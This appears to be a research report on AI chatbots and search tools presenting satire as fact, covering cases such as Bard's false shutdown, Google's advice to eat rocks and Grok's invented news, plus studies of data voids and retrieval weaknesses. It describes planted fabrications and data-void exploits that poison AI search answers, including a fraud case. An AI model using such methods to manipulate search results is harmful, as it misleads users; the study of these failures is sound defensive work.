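| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.68 | 1.97 | 2.01 | 2.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.08 | 4.14 | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.48 | 4.54 | Not tested | Not tested |

The choice of model mattered far more than the prompt. One Betoota story jokes that Canada, which is very good at winter sports, is a "minnow nation" that surprised everyone at the Winter Olympics with its first gold medal. A small model correctly named the real skier and his event but treated Canada as a real underdog. It scored 4 for its explanation and 1 for the real-world target. This mistake would be hard to spot in a news summary because most of the details are true.

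An Onion story about a man who reaches the bottom of an ice cream carton "right when he was hitting his stride" caused a different problem. With either prompt, the model gave the man and his carton as the target of the satire. According to the automated judge, the target was the use of sporting language to describe overeating.

The narrator prompt improved the small models' explanations, but probably not because of the literary theory. A prompt with the same four steps and no mention of narrators produced better explanations in seven of eight comparisons. The models were also poor at identifying the type of narrator. Llama and Qwen2.5 called most narrators naive, while Mistral called most of them madmen. Each model favored the same type for both sites, so the models seem to have completed the prompt's steps without drawing much on the article.

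The reason the GPT-5.6 models did so much better is less clear. They mostly answered without searching, so they must have relied on the article and their training.

The scores all come from one automated judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which saw the article and the answer but had no verified information about the real events. Three of the researchers also rated 50 answers, but all of these came from Llama-3.1-8B, so nobody compared the GPT-5.6 scores with human ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none, agreement among the three was 0.78 for the real-world target, 0.36 for the explanation and −0.11 for the description of the surface story. The judge was stricter than they were, with an average of 1.98 for the target against their 2.70, and may have exaggerated how badly the small models did. The scores also don't measure how often a model would mistake satire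 for news, because every prompt presented its article as satire.

### Satire about AI

None of these collections is devoted to satire about AI. SeLeRoSa has a category for information technology and science, but its articles date from February 2018 or earlier, well before ChatGPT. The Onion and Betoota articles cover general news.

Some findings about political satire probably carry over to satire about AI. A satirical site is likely to write about chatbots in much the same style as it writes about politicians, so a classifier that depends on style should do about equally well on both. Judging the content may be harder, because a model needs to know something about how AI companies describe their products and about the recent events that a story exaggerates. Scores on older political satire can't measure that knowledge.

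### How often people believe satire

People do not always recognise satire either. In 2019 the fact-checking site Snopes checked a story from The Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical site, and the columnist David French complained that the story was "obvious satire". Garrett, Bond and Poulsen, communication researchers who were surveying Americans at the time, responded in *Too many people think satirical news is real* (2019). Their example of satire that is hard to recognise was a claim from The Onion that John Bolton, then US national security adviser, had called an attack on two Saudi oil tankers "an attack on all Americans". The claim might sound plausible to a reader who does not know its source.

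Poulsen, Bond and Garrett published a fuller analysis in *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news* (2023). Every two weeks for six months, a polling company asked a panel of Americans about political claims spreading on social media. The analysis covers 480 Democrats and Republicans and 120 false claims, 48 of them from satirical news. A noticeable number of people believed claims that started as satire, though fewer than believed other falsehoods.

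Poulsen and colleagues suggest that satire might be easier to disbelieve than other false content because its claims are often absurd and many satirical sites carry disclaimers. But it might also be harder to disbelieve, because written satire has no audience laughter to mark the joke, and readers who don't know the real events may not notice what the writer has changed. Real politicians also behave outrageously often enough that an invented story can seem believable.

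These results are not a human baseline for models, because the participants judged only the claims and never saw the satirical articles. Some participants may have heard the claims from someone who repeated the joke as fact. A model is in a similar position when a search result contains the claim but doesn't name the satirical site it came from.

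## When have AI search tools and assistants presented jokes as fact?

Since 2023, users and journalists have repeatedly caught chatbots and AI search tools presenting jokes as fact. Many of these cases first appeared as screenshots on social media, which are easy to forge. When many such screenshots of Google's answers spread in May 2024, the company said that a very large number were fake, including some that showed advice on leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant. Most of the cases described here are better documented, because a journalist saw the answer, the company acknowledged it or researchers kept a copy.

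### Bard's false closure

In March 2023 Google released a preview of Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. Juan Buis, who writes the text in apps, asked Bard how soon Google would shut it down. Bard answered that Google had already done so on 21 March, "after less than six months since its launch", because too few people had adopted it. When Buis asked for more reasons, Bard gave him a list. Windows Central's *Google Bard says it's 'already shut down' in obvious mistake* pointed out that Google had launched the preview only the day before.

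Bard's answer went back to a Hacker News comment joking that Google would close Bard in a year, probably a jab at the company's habit of discontinuing its products. Hacker News is a discussion site popular with programmers. The Verge's *Google and Microsoft's chatbots are already citing one another* (2023) adds that someone else had used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage of the closure. Bard may have taken details missing from the joke, such as Google's supposed commitment to keep exploring AI, from that fake coverage, or made them up.

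On 22 March Tom Warren, an editor at The Verge, found that Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat, was also telling people that Bard had closed. Its source was the Windows Central article, whose headline called the claim an "obvious mistake". The error had spread in four steps:

1. A Hacker News user joked that Google would close Bard in a year.
2. Bard presented the closure as something that had already happened.
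3. Buis posted Bard's answer on Twitter, and Windows Central reported it as a mistake.
4. Bing Chat found that report and cited it as evidence that Bard had closed.

Only Bard's mistake came from treating a joke as fact. Bing cited an accurate news article but repeated the claim that the article was correcting. Sean Endicott, who wrote the article, complained in Windows Central's *Google Bard and Bing Chat made it look like I shared fake news* (2023) that Bing had linked to his work without showing the headline. A reader who saw only the answer and the link could have thought he was the source of the false story.

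Google had warned from the start that Bard would make factual errors. The Verge called such disclaimers a flimsy defence, given how people use chatbots. The Verge saw Bing's answer change to the correct one before the Verge story was finished, while Endicott described a period in which Bing would not answer questions on the subject. Bing then began answering that Bard was still running and that the earlier claim had been an error, citing the same Endicott article it had cited for the false claim.

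### Google's advice to eat rocks

In May 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, which are summaries above its ordinary search results, across the United States. Users soon shared the answer to "How many rocks should I eat?" According to The Journal (2024), an Irish news site, the overview cited geologists at the University of California, Berkeley, and recommended "at least one small rock per day". It also suggested gravel, geodes or pebbles with each meal, and hiding rocks in ice cream or peanut butter.

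The advice came from an article in The Onion, but the overview linked to ResFrac, a geological software company that had republished the text on its website. A system that rated the page by its publisher would therefore have found a technical firm with some apparent authority on rocks.

Google said that almost nobody had asked the question about eating rocks before the screenshots spread, and that few web pages discussed it seriously. A search with so few serious results is called a data void, and a joke can rank first in it. Google also said that AI Overviews generally don't make things up, because they show only information supported by top web results. The answer about rocks met that standard, since the page it linked to recommended eating them.

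Warren noticed that the same advice had appeared in Google's featured snippets, the older feature that displays an extract from a web page above the results. Google's systems had already selected a joke as the best available answer, so the error did not depend on a language model writing a summary.

Another overview included advice to mix about an eighth of a cup of glue into pizza sauce, which The Journal traced to a facetious comment in a ten-year-old Reddit thread. GeekWire reported a less absurd case involving a 2022 story from The Needling, a satirical site in Seattle. In the story, geologists promise readers that Mount Rainier will not erupt during their lifetime, "with Possible Exception of Very End". Google's overviews began using it for searches about an eruption. A data void is a weaker explanation here, because geologists have written a great deal about Mount Rainier. Without its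 last few words, the joke is also a fairly reassuring forecast that a reader would have little reason to doubt.

Google at first dealt with bad answers by turning off the overview for each affected query. Ryan Meade, its public policy manager in Ireland, said that most of them came from searches for uncommon information with few results. At the end of May Google announced more than a dozen technical changes, and described several of them:

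- It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, which should not get an overview, and limited the use of satire and humour.
- It limited the use of posts by ordinary users in answers where they could give misleading advice.
- It restricted overviews for types of queries where they had been less helpful.
- It tightened the rules for health questions. For hard news, it already aimed to show no overviews at all.

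Google did not explain how it identified satire or how much it still allowed. It said that overviews had broken its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries, but those policies cover harmful or obscene material, so a harmless joke presented as fact would not count as a violation.

### Roundabouts and time zones

Jokes were still presented as fact after these changes. In April 2020 Ben Black, who runs a community news site in the Welsh town of Cwmbran, published an April Fools' story claiming that Guinness World Records had recognised the town for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He made up the number and a quotation from a resident. Black marked the story as a prank that afternoon.

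Five years later he searched for his old April Fools' stories. He told the BBC (*'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'*, 2025) that he was shocked to find an AI Overview stating that Cwmbran reportedly had the world's highest concentration of roundabouts. An article below it, from a site for learner drivers, made the same claim. A larger national news site had also copied the story the day after he published it, and he had never managed to get that version taken down.

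The label Black put on his own page did not appear on the copies. It is unclear which page the overview relied on. The word "reportedly" signaled some uncertainty, but it gave readers no hint that the report was a joke. Google told the BBC it was looking into the matter. Black said the experience had put him off writing more fake stories.

In June 2025, Google's and Meta's AI tools repeated a story from The Beaverton, a Canadian satirical site. The 2024 article, by Janel Comeau, said that Cape Breton, an island in Nova Scotia, would create a "new, more annoying time zone". Daily Hive reported that both tools cited the article when asked whether the island had its own time zone. Olson (2025), in a mailing-list post titled *Cape Breton Island "time zone"*, quoted Comeau's account that both companies' searches put the island 12 minutes ahead of the mainland. CBC News also covered the case in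 *A satirical article said Cape Breton has its own time zone* (2025).

The tools used this story even though they cited The Beaverton itself, a well-known satirical outlet, whereas the rocks answer depended on a copy. Comeau's headline announced a future time zone, but the answers described one that already existed, the same kind of change Bard had made to the Hacker News joke.

### Comedy from a public broadcaster

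An outlet's name is less informative when the outlet publishes both news and comedy. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, found an example of this in a large test of AI assistants it ran with the BBC, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). On 4 June 2025, Radio France, one of the participants, asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had done a Nazi salute and told it to use Radio France sources. Gemini answered that Musk had allegedly done one, and cited a comedy segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts" as its source.

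Gemini quoted a lewd joke about Musk's right arm from a satirical segment without mentioning that it came from a comedy programme. It also altered the wording of another line from the segment. Its link led to a video from the Telegraph, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information in the answer, so a reader who followed it would not have found the comedy segment.

Musk really had made a gesture that people were arguing about. The satire added a joke and an opinion, which Gemini presented as Radio France's reporting. The instruction to use Radio France sources probably made this mistake more likely, because it steered Gemini towards the broadcaster's output whether or not a suitable news report turned up. Without that instruction, Gemini might have based its answer on other outlets.

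Perplexity, an AI search engine, made a similar mistake when Radio France asked it why people hate Tesla. Perplexity's answer drew on a satirical column to claim that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla could now provoke hostility. The answer was otherwise factual and did not mark the claim as satire. The claim is believable, and may well be true of some families, so a reader would be unlikely to check it.

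### News that Grok wrote from jokes

In April 2024 X, formerly Twitter, offered paying subscribers automatic news summaries, which its chatbot, Grok, wrote from users' posts. On 16 April the basketball player Klay Thompson missed all ten of his shots in a game that ended his team's season. Basketball fans call a bad miss a "brick". Grok then produced a news item accusing Thompson of throwing bricks through house windows.

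Awful Announcing, a site about sports media, quotes the item, in which the authorities are investigating, the community is "shaken" and Thompson has yet to comment. Engadget's *X’s AI bot is so dumb it can’t tell the difference* (2024) also covered the item, and The Decoder (2024) reproduced an image of it, so there is little doubt that it appeared. The source was apparently a popular post by a fan account for the Los Angeles Lakers, a rival team, but many fans were making the same joke and Grok may have drawn on several posts.

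The Decoder noted that Grok had made up numerous details, such as the absence of injuries. The rocks answer stayed close to its source, whereas Grok took a joke literally and then added details typical of a news report about vandalism. X's only safeguard was a notice under the item that Grok "is an early feature and can make mistakes" and that readers should verify its output.

Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Grok Creates Bizarre Fake News About the Solar Eclipse* reported that Grok wrote the headline "Sun's Odd Behavior: Experts Baffled" after users joked that the sun had disappeared during a solar eclipse. It was one of several such stories that month. Gizmodo Australia lists another, in which Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, had sent police officers to the Earth's core.

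### Fabrications planted as tests

Some people have published false information to see whether AI systems would repeat it. These fabrications make useful tests because the experimenter knows exactly what went online and when, though they are not satire, even when they are funny.

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, put an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. He invented a contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first, ahead of real reporters, who had given permission, and imaginary ones. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said that within 24 hours both Google and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking to anyone who asked about it.

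Germain wrote in his BBC article that Anthropic's Claude was not fooled and that the other chatbots sometimes noted that the ranking might be a joke. After he added "this is not satire" to his page, the chatbots seemed for a while to take it more seriously. This was an informal observation, and chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so the new wording may not have caused the change. If it did, a short false statement about the page's genre was enough to override the chatbots' correct doubts.

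Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take Germain's title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the AI tool she targeted still named Germain as champion. Germain suspects that his claim had an advantage because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated it, even though the BBC article explained that it was false. Bing made a similar mistake in 2023, when it treated a correction as support for the claim being corrected.

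Germain also invented a ranking of traffic police by their skill with hula hoops. During the interview, Kendra Pierre-Louis of Scientific American searched for it on Google and received an AI Overview about an Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami, who could supposedly direct traffic while spinning three hoops. Google and OpenAI had told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it. Like the rocks question, his hot dog ranking of journalists and his hula hoop ranking of police were data voids, because nobody else had a reason to write about those subjects.

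Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested a more serious subject. In early 2024 she and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly linked to computer screens. They described it in two blog posts and in two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post studies before other scientists have reviewed them. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* lists some of the clues they left:

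- The lead author's name translates as "lying loser".
- The funding came from the Galactic Triad and Lord of the Rings.
- The acknowledgements thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise.
- At least one of the papers stated, "This entire paper is made up."

By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. Some of these answers responded to questions that named bixonimania, but others responded to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light that did not mention it.

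When Nature reported the experiment in April 2026, those answers were two years old and the companies had since replaced the models, so the test is poor evidence of how a current chatbot would behave. It does show that plain statements in a document did not always stop earlier systems from repeating its contents. Some scientists also cited the preprints in their own work, apparently without having read them.

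Fraudsters can exploit this weakness too. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports the FBI's allegation that an Oregon man manipulated AI Overviews so that women would believe he was a professional American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of victims. A false page can also mislead people it wasn't aimed at. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, July 2026) describes how Google's AI answers briefly convinced Elliott that he had missed something major in an investigation. The source turned out to be a fictional website for a real company.

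### Jokes about AI companies

The false claim that Bard had been shut down still appears to be the only well-documented case in which a chatbot based an answer about an AI company on a joke. The cases from the second half of 2026 involve fraud, fictional websites and other fabrications. AI tools may have become better at handling satire about their own industry, but a lack of reports is weak evidence for that.

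In July 2026 NewsBiscuit published a satirical article, *Open AI plays down 'rogue' incident* (cliveoseman, 2026). The headline could easily pass for business news, but the description in the page's code welcomes "our new robot overlords". If a chatbot told a user that OpenAI had played down such an incident, the user would probably find it plausible and have no reason to post a screenshot.

The public cases are a skewed sample. When an AI answer tells people to eat rocks, they share it because the mistake is obvious and funny. In the Cwmbran and Cape Breton cases, the writers recognised their own jokes. A believable false answer is less likely to be reported, because someone has to know that the original was satire.

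### How common are these errors?

The largest relevant study, by the EBU and the BBC, involved 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they put 30 questions, based on what audiences search for, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

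They judged whether each answer was accurate, was supported by its sources, separated opinion from fact, added opinions that seemed to come from the broadcaster, and gave enough context. They counted an issue as significant if it could materially affect the answer, for example by misleading the reader. By this standard, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. The table compares the assistants.

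| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Context | Opinion and fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% | 8% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% | 6% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% | 6% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 14% | 6% |

Most of these problems did not involve satire. Gemini's total was high mainly because it left out links and attributed claims to the wrong source. The study had no separate category for satire, so an answer based on a joke could count as a sourcing problem, a failure to separate opinion from fact, or both.

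The EBU report mentions satire from Radio France in answers by both Gemini and Perplexity, and from Dutch public broadcasting in an answer by Perplexity. That makes at least three cases among the 3,062 answers that journalists reviewed, including answers to extra questions chosen by individual broadcasters. This rate of about one in a thousand is a minimum, because the journalists were not asked to count satire and the report presents these cases as examples.

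The design could also have raised or lowered the true number. The questions concerned major events such as tariffs and elections, which get plenty of serious reporting, so data voids should have been rare. But telling an assistant to use one broadcaster's material may have led it to comedy programmes it would otherwise have ignored. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, which suggests that they would also have tried to answer a question whose only source was a joke.

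In the BBC's own part of the research, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the first round, for which the BBC collected answers in December 2024, to 37% in the second. The comparison is approximate because the questions and some of the product versions changed. All of the models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The study left out AI Overviews, so the 45% figure does not cover the product which gave the rocks, Cwmbran and Cape Breton answers. AI Overviews often did not appear for current news questions, which fits Google's stated aim of not showing them for hard news.

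Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, published a test in August 2026. Starting in February, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim they were checking, just before publishing their own article. They asked again afterwards to see whether the article had changed the answers. In the first five months they found 39 major errors. For example, several models wrongly described an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real.

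Full Fact did not publish the total number of questions, so this figure cannot be turned into an error rate. It also did not count satire separately, and most of the errors concerned fake images or real footage with a false description. Some answers improved after Full Fact published its article, as Bing's had after the Bard episode. Grok's corrected answer no longer attributed an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but it wrongly said that he was not the mayor.

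OpenAI and Google disputed how well the test reflected ordinary use. Full Fact had used a developer interface, which OpenAI said was not the typical ChatGPT experience. OpenAI also objected that some questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. X did not reply. The objections have some merit, but Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, and by then there were fact checks online for Gemini to find.

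Tests of other false claims have given very different results. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put ten false claims to 11 leading chatbots in January 2026 for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Neither result applies directly to satire, because fact-checkers often publish corrections of political falsehoods, but few people would write one for a joke about time zones.

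Checking whether cited sources support a claim is a common way of measuring accuracy, but it would miss satire. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, describes an analysis in which one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacked support from the cited sources. That analysis would have counted the advice to eat rocks as supported, because the satirical page that Google cited gave the same advice.

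## Why would a system repeat satire that its model can recognise?

A model may recognise that a source is unreliable and still use it. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave language models a factual question and a made-up document that answered it, together with 15 irrelevant documents. The made-up document imitated fan fiction, a post on the anonymous forum 4chan or an unsigned conspiratorial text. They told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and to answer "I don't know" if they had no reliable information. OpenAI's o3 still repeated the figure from the fan fiction 99.8% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on this task, did so 71.3% of the time. Yet all the models could rank the sources correctly when asked directly.

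A search-augmented system adds another difficulty, because a text may lose its signs of satire before the model reads it. An invented example makes the losses easier to follow. Suppose that a satirical site, The Brackwater Herald, publishes this item about a company called Larkmoor AI and its chatbot, Osbert:

> **Larkmoor AI to switch off chatbot on Fridays**
>
> Larkmoor AI will switch off its Osbert chatbot every Friday from March, after an internal review found that its answers got worse towards the end of the week. Business customers will receive a credit for the lost day.
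>
> Osbert will spend its first long weekend at a lake with a label printer it met at a trade fair.

The page also has a comic slogan and a "Satire" tag. A strong current model would probably recognise the joke if it saw the whole page. But when a user who has heard about the story second-hand asks, "Why is Larkmoor AI switching off Osbert on Fridays?", the model at first sees only that question.

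### Questions that only a joke answers

The researchers Golebiewski and boyd described data voids in search engines before chatbots could search the web. A void can form when news breaks, before reporters have published anything, or when people search for a newly coined term. Satire probably creates voids too, since reporters rarely cover an event that did not happen. Larkmoor, for example, has published nothing about closing Osbert on Fridays because it has no plan to do so.

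Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested how chatbots handle a claim that only one web page covers. They invented 56 claims, for example that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, published one page about each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The pages appeared in 31% of the answers, and in 42% when the researchers excluded the sites that search engines were least likely to find. Only 27% of the answers that used or cited the invented material included a warning. The pages imitated serious articles, so a page with visible jokes might have less success.

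Most questions are about topics that mainstream outlets have covered, so they do not lead into a data void. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions based on Russian disinformation to four chatbots, and only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Links to the disinformation sites appeared almost entirely in answers about obscure details that mainstream outlets had not covered.

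In a second task, Ahdritz and Kleiman added a reliable document that contradicted the fan fiction, and o3's error rate fell from 99.8% to between 3% and 8%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the model could now give an answer instead of having to decline. But nobody is likely to publish a correction about Osbert unless the joke spreads widely enough to attract a fact-checker.

After its search, the model therefore has three titles: "Larkmoor AI to switch off chatbot on Fridays", "Osbert plans and pricing" and "Do four-day weeks work?" Only the first answers the question.

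### Ranking by resemblance

The first title would probably also rank highest. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) examined search programs that turn a query and a document into lists of numbers and compare them. The programs favoured short documents, exact matches of names, repeated names and relevant sentences near the beginning. When a document combined such features but did not contain the answer, the programs ranked it above a document with the answer more than 90% of the time. The Larkmoor item is short and opens with the company's name and the claim. But commercial search engines use many other signals, and the experiment did not include satire, so the item's high rank is an inference.

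Language models have shown a similar preference when reading the results. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models of that time, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, pairs of web passages with opposite answers to a disputed question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They measured how often the model's answer agreed with each passage. Models agreed with a passage substantially more often when it had an added line saying it was about the question. Adding scientific references did not help, although people often take them as a sign of reliability.

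AI search also uses pages that a person would be unlikely to reach through ordinary search. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that more than 40% of the links in Google's AI Overviews were missing from the top 100 ordinary results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Gemini and AI Overviews used popular websites less than ordinary Google search did, but were not significantly more likely to use inherently bad ones, such as sites with security threats. Satirical sites could easily fall outside that category. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that most sources cited by chat assistants were highly credible, though GPT-4o and GPT-5 searched more widely than some rivals and encountered unreliable material more often.

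Even for well-reported news, choosing the wrong page is a common cause of error. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 14 consecutive days in February 2026. Each day, a model wrote multiple-choice questions about specific details in articles from six regional BBC services, for a total of 2,100 questions in six languages and 12,600 answers. The chatbots averaged 88.1% accuracy, and four exceeded 90%, but scores were 16 to 17 percentage points lower in a one-day trial without answer options.

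Three language models classified the 1,497 errors:

| Main cause of error | Share |
|---|---|
| The chatbot found no sufficiently relevant material | 38.8% |
| It found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| It had the right information but formatted its answer badly | 9.2% |
| It put its own reasoning or prior beliefs above the evidence | 8.2% |
| It misread the correct source | 3.3% |
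| Other causes | 7.8% |

All three classifiers agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, the first two causes account for 71.5% of the errors, while misreading was rare. In one case, a BBC Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but a chatbot found an English page that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. Suzgun and colleagues did not test satire, but a system that found the Larkmoor item would make a similar mistake by accurately reporting a page it should not have relied on.

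### Copies without the outlet's name

Suppose the first result is a copy of the item on an automated site called Workplace Software Digest. The copy has no slogan or satire tag, and its address is that of a business software site. Satire lost its labels in this way in the incidents with Google's advice on rocks and the Cwmbran roundabouts.

Extraction can also remove a page's address, date and headings, as it did when Wan and colleagues kept only the plain text of each web page. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, also omitted addresses and dates, so that models would have to judge the text alone. Commercial search tools usually supply at least a title and an address, but it is unclear how often their extraction removes a satire label. In the example, the model now has the headline, the story and the name "Workplace Software Digest".

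The original name might have made matters worse. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, and attributed the facts to invented sources. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Because the newspapers were invented, the models could judge them only by their names, which followed patterns such as "The [place] Herald". A model that had never encountered The Brackwater Herald might therefore give it some of the trust it gives to newspapers. Real satirical sites, such as The Betoota Advocate, also use names like these.

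*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models' preferences for particular sources sometimes completely override the effect of the content. A model's strong learned distrust of The Onion could therefore protect a user, but it would not apply to an unlabelled copy of an Onion article on a software company's site.

### The missing paragraph

The model may not even read the whole copy. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked models about facts that had changed after their training, such as a footballer's club or the head of a company. With its normal web search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered from search snippets without opening a page in 53.6% of the cases in which it searched. Asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed that he was, although Enrique Lores had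 taken over five months earlier.

The researchers also gave Luna and several open models identical search results. Across all the models, 6.4% of answers based only on snippets were out of date, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened. Opening pages may not have caused the difference, because models may open pages more often for some kinds of question than for others.

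Systems that use longer excerpts can also leave out the joke. Wan and colleagues selected the 512-token passage (a few hundred words) closest in meaning to the question, and Naphade selected a single paragraph in a similar way. These methods could miss a sentence about a label printer at a lake, which has little in common with a question about why a chatbot is closing. The search program may also have ranked the page without considering that sentence, since *SAGE* (2026) notes that some retrievers mainly represent the beginning of a document.

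The model now has only this sentence: "Larkmoor AI will switch off its Osbert chatbot every Friday from March, after an internal review found that its answers got worse towards the end of the week." It leaves out everything absurd about Osbert's long weekend. These experiments did not measure how often excerpts from satirical articles leave out the joke, but the overviews that dropped the ending of the Mount Rainier story show that it can happen.

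### A question that takes the joke for granted

The user asked why Larkmoor was closing Osbert on Fridays, assuming that it was. The excerpt in the model's context seems to support that assumption, but the question and the excerpt both come from the same joke.

Suzgun and colleagues tested how chatbots handle false premises by changing one detail in questions about real American and Canadian news while keeping the wording plausible. For example, an article attributed a 53% figure to the Center for Progressive Reform, but the altered question named the Heritage Foundation. The chatbot could choose "Insufficient information to answer" instead of accepting the error. Four chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% on the ordinary questions did much worse on 100 altered ones. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, gives results for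 individual models.

| Model | Flagged or corrected the false premise | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Noticing the mistake and giving the right answer were partly separate abilities. Claude often identified the false detail but still chose a wrong option, while Grok sometimes found the correct facts without pointing out the error. Claude's failure may be less harmful to news readers, because a warning gives them a reason to doubt the answer.

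The test covered only four days of English-language news, and companies have since released stronger models. It may also have been easier than a question about satire, because each altered question was based on a real event and a search could return accurate reports. A search about Osbert instead returns a page that supports the false premise. Asking more sceptically might help, but in the experiment by Guerra and colleagues it only slightly reduced the use of invented pages.

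### Accurate summaries of false stories

The model now answers, "Larkmoor AI is switching off Osbert on Fridays because an internal review found that its answers got worse towards the end of the week." Every part of this answer is false, although the excerpt supports all of it.

Developers and researchers often check an answer for faithfulness, meaning whether its sources support its claims. This catches details that the model made up, but a satirist's inventions pass because they are in the source. Google wrote that its overview on eating rocks had "faithfully linked" to one of the few sites that addressed the question. Rewarding models for faithful summaries may also train them to repeat satire accurately, though none of the studies here tested this.

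Measures of faithfulness could account for the reliability of sources. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how models handle contradictory documents, currently treats all documents equally. It also reports a small experiment in which a model assessed the trustworthiness of documents before rewriting its answers. The score on a test of common misconceptions rose only from 85.03 to 85.19, but the experiment used a single light-touch prompt, so it is a weak test of the idea.

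Ahdritz and Kleiman found that unreliable material also got into models' summaries when a reliable source was available. They gave the models one reliable and one unreliable document about the same invented subject, with different facts, and told them to discard untrustworthy sources. Information from fan fiction still influenced 49% to 56% of o3's summaries, depending on the reliable source, and 7% to 25% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one case, Gemini's reasoning described fan fiction as "creative writing, not a factual source", but its first draft alluded to a grant programme that existed only in the story, and its final summary named the programme.

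The user is unlikely to discover the mistake by checking the source. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) cites a Pew Research study in which people clicked on a source in Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits. Someone who did click would find the copy on Workplace Software Digest, where the label printer might reveal that the story is a joke.

### Repetition that looks like confirmation

A week later, a newsletter discusses "Osbert's four-day week" and a forum user complains about losing access on Fridays. A new search gives the model three texts that appear to support the claim, all derived from the Herald's joke.

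Repetition can outweigh a model's usual preference for reliable sources. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 models one table from a government agency and two identical tables from social media users that contradicted one of its facts. All 13 favoured the social media version, even when both social media tables came from the same user. But when the researchers named two users above a single table, the models kept their preference for the government. The models were apparently responding more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it.

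A search system can remove exact copies fairly easily, but rewritten ones are harder to remove. Naphade asked four models 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, then gave them up to ten documents that contradicted their initial answers. Paraphrases of one document reversed between 70% and 77% of the answers, while separate documents reversed between 63% and 68%. When an answer did reverse, it took about 1.4 separate documents on average, or about 2 paraphrases. So enough rewritten versions of one story could change more answers than separate documents did, although they were not always stronger evidence to the models.

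These experiments used fictional facts and public controversies, so we can only infer that retellings of satire have the same effect. A retelling may be more convincing than the original, because a newsletter writer who believes the story will leave out the joke. Corrections can add to the problem if a system takes from them only the claim they repeat, as Bing did with the report on the false story that Bard had closed.

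### Would a stronger model be enough?

These failures may disappear as models improve. The models that Ahdritz and Kleiman tested date from 2025 or earlier, and those that reasoned before answering already did much better when a reliable source contradicted an unreliable one. With fan fiction as the unreliable source, GPT-4o's error rate was between 24% and 28%, while o3's was at most 8%. Newer models may do better still, and they explain satire well when they have the article.

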